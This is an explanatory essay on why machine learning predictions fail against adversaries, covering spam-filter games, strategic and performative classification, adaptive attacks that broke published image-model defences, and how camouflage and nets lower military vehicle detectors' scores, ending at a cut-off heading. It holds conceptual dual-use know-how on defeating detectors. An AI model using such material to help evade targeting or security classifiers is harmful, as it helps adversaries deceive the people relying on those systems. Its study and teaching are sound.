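# When machine learning predictions fail under adversarial deception and camouflage

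## What does a machine learning prediction need in order to be reliable?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armies use these programs, called models, to find vehicles in aerial pictures, banks use them to detect fraudulent payments, and security firms use them to recognise malicious software. In each case, somebody gains when the model is wrong. The owner of the vehicles wants the model to overlook them, and the fraudster wants to pass for an honest customer. A person or organisation that gains from a model's errors and acts to cause them is an adversary. An adversary's chances of success depend on what the model needs in order to predict correctly.

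### Prediction from examples

In machine learning, "prediction" covers more than forecasts of the future. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, take prediction to mean "the process of filling in missing information" from the data at hand. The missing information could be tomorrow's rainfall, the French translation of an English sentence, or whether a grey smudge in a photograph is a truck.

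A model acquires this ability in training. In supervised training, which *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022) explains for military readers, developers give the model many examples, each with a recorded answer called a label. The model guesses, an algorithm compares the guess with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over all the examples. A person usually supplies the labels, as when somebody looked at each of the early pictures of a stop sign and marked it as one.

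Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the model. A label is the answer someone recorded, and the training algorithm cannot check it against the ground truth. Whitty, like much of the field, uses the term "ground-truth labels", which blurs this distinction.

Success on the training examples proves little, because a model can do well on them by fitting their quirks (overfitting). Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and test the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into a training set and a test set the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the statistical reason for it. The model is fixed before the test and does not depend on which examples are in the test set, so its error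 rate there is an ordinary sample average. If the true error rate is e and the test set has n independent examples, the measured rate will typically differ from e by about √(e(1−e)/n). For a true rate of 10% and 1,000 examples, that is just under one percentage point. This calculation does not apply to the training examples, because the model was fitted to them.

Scores obtained this way can be very high. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for years to test machine learning methods, but the people who wrote those digits had nothing to gain from a misreading.

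A conventional program is correct if it behaves as intended on every input, and a programmer can sometimes prove that it does. Tang (2026) points out in *Machine Learning* that any claim about how a learned program will handle cases outside its training set requires an assumption. The usual assumption, as worded in lecture slides from Columbia University, is that the training data are a "representative" sample of the population, meaning independent draws from the same distribution. New cases must also come from that distribution, and if they don't, there is a distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston but would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Testing the model on held-back Houston pictures could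 not reveal this problem.

### One thousand sites

In an invented example, an analyst has pictures of 1,000 sites, 100 of which hold a vehicle. A detector, which is a model that decides whether a given kind of thing is present, checks every picture. It reports 90 of the 100 vehicles, but it also reports a vehicle at 45 (5%) of the 900 empty sites.

| | Detector reports a vehicle | Detector reports nothing | Total |
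|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Site empty | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 10 vehicles the detector fails to report are misses, or false negatives. The 45 reports from empty sites are false alarms, or false positives. Recall is the share of real targets the detector reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real targets, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. So one report in three is wrong, even though the detector is right at 945 of the 1,000 sites.

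Precision also depends on how common vehicles are. In a quieter region with 10 vehicles among 1,000 sites, the same detector would find 9 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 15% even without any deception.

Different kinds of deception change different cells of the table. Camouflage alters a real target to make it harder to detect or identify. It moves vehicles from the 90 detected to the 10 missed, which lowers recall. A decoy is a false target built so that the detector will report it as real. Placing one at an empty site moves that site from the 855 correctly classified as empty to the 45 false alarms, which lowers precision.

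In practice, the analyst sees only the table's bottom row, which shows 135 reports and 865 sites without a report. To find out how many of each are right, the analyst needs knowledge from a source other than the detector.

### Three conditions

The figures of 90% and 67% will describe the analyst's next 1,000 sites if those sites resemble the tested ones and three other conditions hold. The labels must match the ground truth. There must be feedback, which is evidence about whether a prediction was right that arrives after the prediction is used. Finally, no adversary can have chosen the inputs.

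A reliable prediction needs correct labels, both to train the model and to test it. The same process normally produces both sets of labels, so a mistake in that process affects both. If the annotators marked some well-hidden vehicles as empty ground, the test counts the detector as correct each time it misses one, and the measured recall stays at 90% whatever the true recall is. Adding test pictures labelled by the same annotators will not reveal the mistake. Good labels also take a lot of work to produce. Whitty observes that the thousands or millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs reflect time and resources that may not be available for the unusual sensor data a military system needs.

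Feedback shows whether a model's test score still holds as conditions change after the test. When outcomes are known quickly, such as whether a customer buys a product that a shop's website recommends, developers can track the error rate and retrain the model when it rises. Patrols to the 135 reported sites would provide the same check on the detector's precision, though not on its recall. Feedback can eventually correct false labels and expose an adversary, which perhaps makes it the most valuable of the three conditions. However, feedback is itself a kind of label and can be false in the same ways.

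Past cases are a reliable guide to future ones only when no adversary is adapting to the detector. If a detector looks for vehicles in aerial pictures, the pictures can fairly be treated as independent draws from a fixed distribution as long as terrain, season and habit decide where the vehicles are parked. This no longer holds once the vehicles' owner parks them with the detector in mind. If the detector missed 10 of 100 vehicles, its 10% miss rate is an average over vehicles as they happened to be parked. An owner who finds out what the 10 missed vehicles had in common can park the other 90 the same way, and then the cases depend on the detector. Researchers have formal models of adversaries who react like this.

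The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described eight conditions that favour machine learning, and Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) checks each of them against war. They include large sets of input-output pairs, clear feedback and a function that does not change rapidly. None of the eight, as Lindsay gives them, mentions an opponent. Lindsay finds that war meets nearly all of them poorly, and that only the tolerance for error is easier to meet. Some of the conditions are now dated, such as the requirement that a task involve no long chains of reasoning, but those about data and feedback have held up better.

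In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, and published his reasons, which Lindsay quotes at length. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody could be sure of the characteristics of either before the battle. The enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of an attack, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first real use. Parnas was writing about hand-written rules, but a learned model would also have lacked true labels and feedback, and the enemy would have chosen its inputs.

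### The precedent from human judgment

Psychologists had already asked a similar question about people, namely when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgment, and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes, such as fire commanders who settle on a good plan without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

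Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for reliable intuitive judgment. The environment must have high validity, which means stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman's early work assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army did not meet both conditions. He felt that he knew how each candidate would turn out, and he kept that feeling even after statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no validity. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and that one should examine the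 environment and the person's history of learning it.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau that is relevant to the detector's labels. Shanteau found real expertise in photo interpreters and poor performance in intelligence analysts. Auditors appeared on both of his lists, perhaps because they handle hard figures such as accounts receivable well but are much less good at spotting signs of fraud. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which applies the same conditions to the experts who evaluate AI systems, nevertheless includes intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may satisfy them. Both assessments can be right, since Kahneman and Klein think it normal for a profession to be skilled at some of its tasks and unskilled at others. Anyone who collects labels from analysts therefore needs to consider their skill at the particular task, which their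 job title doesn't establish.

Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before giving his forecast, and he was invariably right because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands. His feedback was prompt and clear, but it misled him about his skill at diagnosis.

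Hogarth and his co-authors distinguish the setting in which someone learns from the target setting in which the lesson is applied. Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager never finds out how those below 10 would have performed. If the new recruits get excellent mentors, their results make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying, the manager may not notice. A learning environment is wicked when the two settings differ systematically, and a larger sample may not help then. If they differ only by random error, the environment is still kind. A held-out test set comes from the learning setting, so it measures how well the model has learned that setting, not how well it will perform once an adversary has changed the target setting.

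Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as environments of high validity, uncertain but learnable, although both are full of people trying to deceive. Poker players bluff, but none of them controls the deck, and the cards are revealed at a showdown. This suggests that opposition alone need not prevent learning. Learning becomes unreliable when the opponent can also shape both the evidence people learn from and the evidence they use to check their conclusions, as opponents in war often can.

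### Where machines differ from experts

The analogy holds in its main point, that the environment limits what any learner can learn from it. Kahneman and Klein's own requirements for using an algorithm are similar to the conditions above. They include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

Machines can predict better than people where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgments were better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in only 8. A formula can detect a faint regularity and apply it the same way each time, which people cannot. The limit of what machines can predict has since moved further. Kahneman and Klein considered the future value of individual stocks and long-range political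 events close to unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one company's AI turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events, and another company's AI beating the stock market by 25%. Whether something can be predicted therefore depends partly on who or what is predicting it. These tasks also provide excellent feedback, because a market settles its bets and a stock has a price every day.

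A human expert keeps learning on the job, but a typical detector doesn't change until someone gathers new labels and retrains it. For this reason, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) distinguishes between learning from static data and learning through interaction. The people who run such a detector have to both receive evidence of its errors and incorporate that evidence into the model.

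Experts can also notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real skill. In an interview with Goldfarb, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, the hosts of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors disagreed about whether models can do this. Seth Benzell proposed a system that has learned to infer rain from umbrellas and is then used during the Hong Kong protests, where people carried umbrellas as a symbol. Andrey Fradkin replied that a reasoning model with internet access would look up the forecast and read the news, and would do better than many people. That seems right for umbrellas. Benzell then supposed that a new government had taken over the weather service and nobody should trust its forecasts. Looking things up protects a model only as long as the adversary has not compromised the source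 it consults.

### Cheap prediction and what it leaves scarce

Goldfarb and Lindsay approach reliability through economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means specifying what each outcome is worth. When machine learning makes prediction cheap, its complements, data and judgment, become more valuable, just as demand for butter grows when bread gets cheaper.

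The detector's 135 reports contain 90 vehicles and 45 empty sites, or two real targets for each false one. For a commander who strikes all of them, the gains outweigh the harm only if the harm of hitting an empty site is less than twice the gain from hitting a vehicle. The detector provides the ratio of real to false targets. How bad it is to bomb an empty site, which may be a farmyard, is a judgment that better image recognition does not supply.

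Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

The risky combination is a clear goal and poor data, because a clear goal does not stop the machine from acting on a wrong prediction. Probasco and colleagues explain that many military tasks lack data because opponents hide their most valuable equipment, which is often rare to begin with. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have enormous quantities of measurements from the same environment they are trying to predict, and they understand the physics. Simulated images can fill some of the gap for tanks and missiles, whose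 mechanics engineers understand and can test, but much less of it for human decisions.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that AI makes people more important in war. Their argument has a weakness. In a formal model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. Goldfarb also grants in the interview that with enough data a model can learn to predict judgments themselves, though he doubts that the data will always exist and notes that tastes change. He still makes the narrower claim that, however accurate the model, somebody has to decide what to do about its remaining errors and how much it is worth spending to reduce them.

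The more serious difficulty for deception is that the table's columns sort data by quantity. Goldfarb and Lindsay do require data to be "unmanipulated", and they warn that an adversary may poison the data or change the problem once a machine has become good at solving it, but the table has no cell for data that are plentiful and false. A field of decoys yields as many clear pictures as a field of tanks, so the task will appear to belong in the top left-hand corner, beside logistics, to whoever is deciding what to automate.

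## Why is an adversary different from ordinary change in the data?

A vehicle detector trained on summer pictures can fail when it snows. Snow falls on tanks, tractors and empty fields alike, whether or not the detector exists. The developers can retrain the model on winter pictures and expect the next snowfall to look much like the last. But the owner of the vehicles looks for whatever makes the detector fail, and looks for another weakness once retraining has fixed the first.

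Methods for learning from drifting data have existed for decades, but they don't solve the problem of an adversary. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods allow the data to change over time, but not in a way that depends on the classifier. In their experiments with spam filters, a filter trained on one collection of emails did only marginally worse on a second collection than a filter trained on the second. But when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all the spam.

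### Average error and worst-case error

Two formulas, here in the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make the difference precise. The average error of a model is

R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct answer. D is the distribution the cases come from, and θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on one case, and E means the average over cases drawn from D. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(θ) is the ordinary error rate that a held-out test set estimates.

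The worst-case error is

ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The new symbols are δ (delta), a change that the adversary makes to the input, and S, the set of changes available to the adversary. For each case, "max" selects the change in S that most worsens the model's prediction. The correct answer y stays the same, because a truck under a net is still a truck. If S includes making no change, ρ(θ) cannot be lower than R(θ).

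Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 vehicles as they happen to be parked, and the owner could move 60 of the other 90 to nearby spots where the detector would miss them too. Its miss rate is 10% on average and 70% in the worst case. A second detector misses 15 vehicles as parked, but only 15 of the other 85 have such a spot nearby, so its rates are 15% and 30%. A test on pictures of vehicles as parked would favour the first detector, even though it would miss more vehicles if the owner moved them to avoid detection.

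### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treat classification as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier starts with a standard spam filter that gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. Adversary knows the weights and can change the message, but each change has a cost. For example, rewriting an advertisement can make it sell less. Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the "minimum cost camouflage", and makes them only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth.

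Classifier then predicts what Adversary will do. For each innocent-looking message, the improved filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when none were disguised. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164. The improved filter also reduced false alarms from 2 to 0 in the added-words test, because a spammer would rarely send a message undisguised, so an undisguised message that looks a little like spam is probably legitimate.

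These results rest on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, nobody has tampered with the training data, and Adversary believes that it still faces the ordinary filter. The last assumption favors the improved filter most, since the 93 misses come from a spammer who has not yet noticed the change. When Dalvi and colleagues let both players keep adapting in the added-words test, the improved filter stayed ahead of the ordinary one, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers added in one round became suspicious, so spammers dropped them. Once the words no longer looked suspicious, spammers used them again.

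### Applicants who adjust their scores

People who react to a model are not always trying to make it fail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant sees it and may then alter his or her features at a cost. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly based on the original features. The two players' interests can coincide, as when a good student gets into a good college, but those of a spammer and a spam filter's operator rarely do.

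Suppose a school admits anyone who scores 50 or more, each extra point costs an applicant 1 in coaching, and admission is worth 10. The coaching raises the score without making the applicant any better. An applicant at 45 can pay 5 to reach 50 and come out 5 ahead. Anyone between 40 and 50 gains by doing the same. Someone at exactly 40 would only break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person doesn't buy coaching.

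If the school raises the threshold to 60, the applicant at 45 would have to add 15 points for a pass that is worth adding only 10, and gives up. The higher threshold therefore stops everyone in the forties who was raising their score to pass. It also affects the honest applicants in the fifties, who previously passed without adding any points. The table shows the school's mistakes if there is one applicant at every whole-number score from 0 to 100 and those at 50 or above deserve a place.

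| Threshold | Everyone adjusts when it pays | Nobody adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 wrong admissions (41 to 49) | No mistakes |
| 60 | 1 wrong rejection (50) | 10 wrong rejections (50 to 59) |

The applicant at exactly 50 would only break even by reaching 60, so the ideal threshold in whole points is 59. Even a threshold that sorts everyone correctly makes qualified people pay for coaching that teaches them nothing. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses a measure of this called the social burden, the least effort a qualified person needs to be accepted. At a threshold of 60, the burden is 5 points for an applicant at 55 and totals 55 points for the ten applicants from 50 to 59. Applicants for whom each point costs more suffer most. If each point costs 2, only those with a true score above 55 gain by reaching 60. An honest applicant with a 59 fails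 if they refuse coaching or don't know that others use it.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is the right remedy when costs are separable. In the simplest version, every state x has a value g(x), and moving from x to y costs max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. The best classifier is then a threshold on g, set higher than it would be if nobody adjusted. An efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. They also tested the method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. With simulated gaming, it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adjusted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

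The limits lie mostly in the costs, which Jury has to know at least roughly. Separable costs also require that moving between any two cases be free in at least one direction, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls unrealistic. The assumption suits test scores, since anyone can lower their score at no cost. It suits vehicles less well, because an army has to pay whether it replaces paint with netting or netting with paint.

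### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Many organisations retrain a model when its predictions get worse, without calculating anyone's costs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the effects of this retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

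They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people have reacted to the model θ. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

The only change from average error is that D now depends on θ, so a new model changes both how cases are classified and which cases appear. Strategic classification is a special case in which D(θ) comes from contestants' best responses. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower risk when each is measured after people have reacted to it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to produces the same model.

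A stable model can be far from optimal, as the 101 applicants show. Suppose the school starts with a threshold of 50, learns afterwards who was truly qualified, and moves the threshold only if another would have made fewer mistakes on the scores it saw. In the first year, ten applicants present a score of exactly 50 and only one is qualified, so the school moves to 51. The next year, ten present a 51 and two are qualified, so it moves to 52. At 54, five of the ten are qualified. On those scores, a higher threshold would replace five wrong admissions with at least five wrong rejections, so the school stays at 54 and makes five mistakes a year. A threshold of 59 would make none once applicants adjusted to it, but it appears to make nine on the scores collected at 54.

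Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. It must also be strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ. Finally, people must react mildly enough that ε, the distance the distribution moves per unit of change in the model, is less than γ/β. If the loss meets one further condition, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

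If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An opponent who always does the opposite of what the model predicts would have this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, gives the same three conditions for the guarantee and adds that even when they hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

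The condition that reactions be mild is hard to meet in war, since an army may repaint a whole fleet after a small update to the enemy's detector. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same reaction, but an adversary who has learned from earlier rounds may react differently the second time.

### Why a fixed test set reveals so little

An adversary chooses cases with the model in mind, so a test on a million pictures of vehicles as parked would measure R(θ) very precisely but leave ρ(θ) unknown. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares defences for a model that matches pictures with text. One defence was the most accurate on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell below 10% when an attacker could change each pixel by 4/255 of its range, and to nearly zero at 16/255.

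Testers can attack the model themselves, but they measure only the attacks they thought of, while the "max" in the formula covers every change in S. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the search was poor. Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. Some defences scramble the gradient without removing the errors, so a standard attack fails to find them and the defence looks strong.

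In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on such gradients, and Athalye and colleagues got around all seven with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). Other researchers later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

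Newer defences have had the same trouble. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and has an image-generating model clean it up, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original proposal reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, presented at a 2025 conference, reduced the accuracy of such defences to below 17.19%, and a further attack reduced it to about 0%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 17.19% comes from a stricter test in which one misread copy of the picture out of several counts as a failure, but the further attack worked even when the defence took a majority vote among the copies. Another defence claimed 72% on CIFAR-10, and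 *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced that to 11%.

Some protection can survive an adaptive attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence and then attacks it with full knowledge of how it works. The defended model's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model under the same attack. When the attack put ten times more weight on evading the defence's detection step, accuracy was 34.7%. Testing only that setting would have overestimated the defence, and even 27.2% may be too high if a better attack exists.

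### Adversaries with limited means

Planning for the worst case can also cause mistakes, because real adversaries have limited money, knowledge and access. If the school sets its threshold at 60 and nobody buys coaching, it makes ten mistakes, one more than it made with a threshold of 50 when everybody bought coaching. Hardt and colleagues therefore also tried hybrids of their classifier and a standard one, which often gave a good compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

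Attacks can be expensive. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a purification defence started from 64 pictures and took two days on two A100s, which are powerful AI chips. That is about an hour and a half of chip time per picture. An army could easily afford this for a missile launcher, but a spammer could not afford it for each of a million messages. Part of the expense is expert labour, which is getting cheaper. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of the real-world defences on its own.

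Attackers are also limited by what they know about the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked pictures, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% against an attacker with full knowledge of it but more than 64% against attackers without direct access. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the all-knowing attacker of earlier work unrealistic, but they show that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer simple classifiers, including spam filters. Hardt and colleagues likewise doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot by watching whom a classifier accepts.

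Restricting access protects a detector less than it protects an ordinary computer system. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, point out that an adversary can deceive a model without breaking into anything, just by controlling the model's inputs. In one experiment they cite, rotating a revolver was enough to make a vision system classify it as a mousetrap.

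Any worst-case figure therefore depends on a guess about S. Much of the research on images lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, partly because such a set is easy to define. An army hiding a truck can't adjust single pixels in the enemy's picture, but it can throw a net over the truck, which changes the picture far more than that set allows. A detector's score against pixel changes may be too pessimistic, because it counts attacks the army can't carry out, or too optimistic, because it leaves out attacks the army can carry out, such as the net.

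## How does camouflage make a detector miss what is there?

A typical detector scores each region of an image by how likely it is to contain a vehicle, and reports only the regions that score above a threshold. A net can therefore hide a truck from the detector by pushing its score just below the threshold, even if the truck is still visible. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) show three simulated vehicles that a detector missed once they carried a pattern designed to fool it. Their scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would recover all three vehicles but also cause more false alarms from empty ground.

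Camouflage can lower a detector's score for an object in three ways. It can reduce the contrast between the object and its background, cover the features that the model relies on, or make the object look unlike anything in the training pictures. A single camouflage net often does all three.

### Blending in, covering up and looking unfamiliar

A detector needs some visible difference between an object and its surroundings to mark the object out. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) tests a detector built for camouflaged animals and gives examples of its remaining failures. In one, a ghost pipefish has the same texture as the rock beside it, and the detector merges the two. In another, the detector picks out a conspicuous striped object and misses the real target.

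Blending in takes more than matching the background's colours. In *SeamCam*, Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026) rated an animal's camouflage by how badly detection software did at finding it. They gave the software a picture and the name of the species, let it propose up to seven regions, and compared the best combination of those regions with the animal's true outline. Less overlap meant a higher camouflage rating. They also asked 94 people to pick the more camouflaged picture from each of a series of pairs. The software's ranking agreed with the majority 78.8% of the time. An older measure, which compares the overall appearance of animal and background, agreed 53.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

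Some animals hide with bold, contrasting markings within the body that break up its outline. The regions that the detector proposes then miss the animal or shift onto background with a similar pattern. Military splinter patterns work the same way.

Covering an object can make a detector miss it by hiding the features that the model has learned to associate with it. For an armoured vehicle, these may include the barrel, turret, hull and tracks. Branches and netting hide some of them and break up the edges of the rest. Which parts are hidden may matter more than how much of the object is hidden. In examples from Karimi Monsefi and colleagues, the software detected partly hidden animals with high confidence when the visible parts were distinctive, but gave low confidence to animals in full view that matched their background.

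A detector can also give a low score to an object that is easy to see because it never learned what the object looks like. Any person would notice a truck painted in zebra stripes, but if all the trucks in the training pictures were green or grey, the model probably won't have learned to connect stripes with trucks. This is a distribution shift in which the adversary chooses how the new images differ from the training images.

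Training on pictures of netted vehicles can help when a model misses them because they look unfamiliar, but it can't recover details that the net hides, such as a turret. A Dutch experiment gives some idea of how much each problem reduces detection.

### An experiment with fifteen kinds of vehicle

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector recognises camouflaged military vehicles. Most of them work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence division. They took a detector already trained on large, general image collections and trained it further on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes.

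The test used 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles from the web, which could be found for only seven of the classes, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. Foliage covered the vehicles in 93 pictures and netting in 141. The other 69 showed multi-spectral covers, which are made to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye. Those 69 pictures came from only four classes. Another 190 pictures showed vehicles from the seven classes without camouflage, for comparison.

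The scores are in mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. For each class, evaluators rank the detector's reports from most to least confident and note the precision each time a report finds another real vehicle. Suppose there are two real vehicles and three reports, of which only the first and third are right. Precision is 100% at the first report and 67% at the third, so the average precision is about 83%. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

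A detection counts as correct only if it names the right class and its box fits the vehicle. Fit is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each ten units square and one sits two units to the side of the other, they share 80 units out of 120, a fit of 0.67. Stein and colleagues averaged the score over ten required levels of fit, from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass four of them. A score of 86.6 therefore does not mean the detector found 86.6% of the vehicles.

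| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added to a quarter | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With synthetic camouflage on a quarter | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With camouflage from a fine-tuned generator on half | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

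Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by 29.8 points. Foliage and netting lowered it the most, which Stein and colleagues attribute to these materials breaking up a vehicle's silhouette, while a multi-spectral cover changes the surface and leaves the shape mostly intact. That explanation is plausible, but the multi-spectral score is an average over only four classes, which may be easier to recognise with or without a cover.

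Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model, Qwen Image Edit, to add camouflage to the training pictures, so that the detector could learn from it without real examples. Its score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, and its performance on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. The test pictures had not changed, so they already contained the information that the retrained detector used. By that reasoning, about 13 of the 30 points lost came from the detector's unfamiliarity with camouflage. The rest may have been lost because the covers hide information, or because the edited pictures failed to reproduce details of real camouflage.

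Plain black bars accounted for part of the gain. When Stein and colleagues drew them across 20% to 40% of a picture, the overall score rose by 5.8 points, apparently because the detector learned to recognise vehicles from their visible parts. On the foliage test, realistic camouflage added another 15.6 points.

The editing model did less well with multi-spectral covers, probably because its training data included few of them. Training the detector on its pictures lowered the score for these covers from 75.4 to 70.9. After Stein and colleagues fine-tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures and made its output half of the training mix, the score rose to 79.8, 4.4 points above the original detector. However, the score for camouflage overall was lower than with the unmodified editing model. Poor synthetic pictures can also make a detector worse. A second editing model, Flux.2 Dev, followed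 instructions less faithfully, and a detector trained only on its pictures scored 30.0 on real camouflage, far below the detector trained without any camouflage.

These results come mostly from close-up pictures taken on the ground, in which the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The detector struggled to tell similar vehicles apart, so much of the loss comes from mislabelled tanks rather than missed ones. The results don't measure how well a net hides a truck from a drone high above. Stein and colleagues also compared the training mixes on the test pictures and highlighted the best, which probably overstates the gains a little. The 4.4-point figure is the least reliable, since it rests on 69 pictures and the underlying scores varied by one to three points between training runs.

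### Patterns computed against a model

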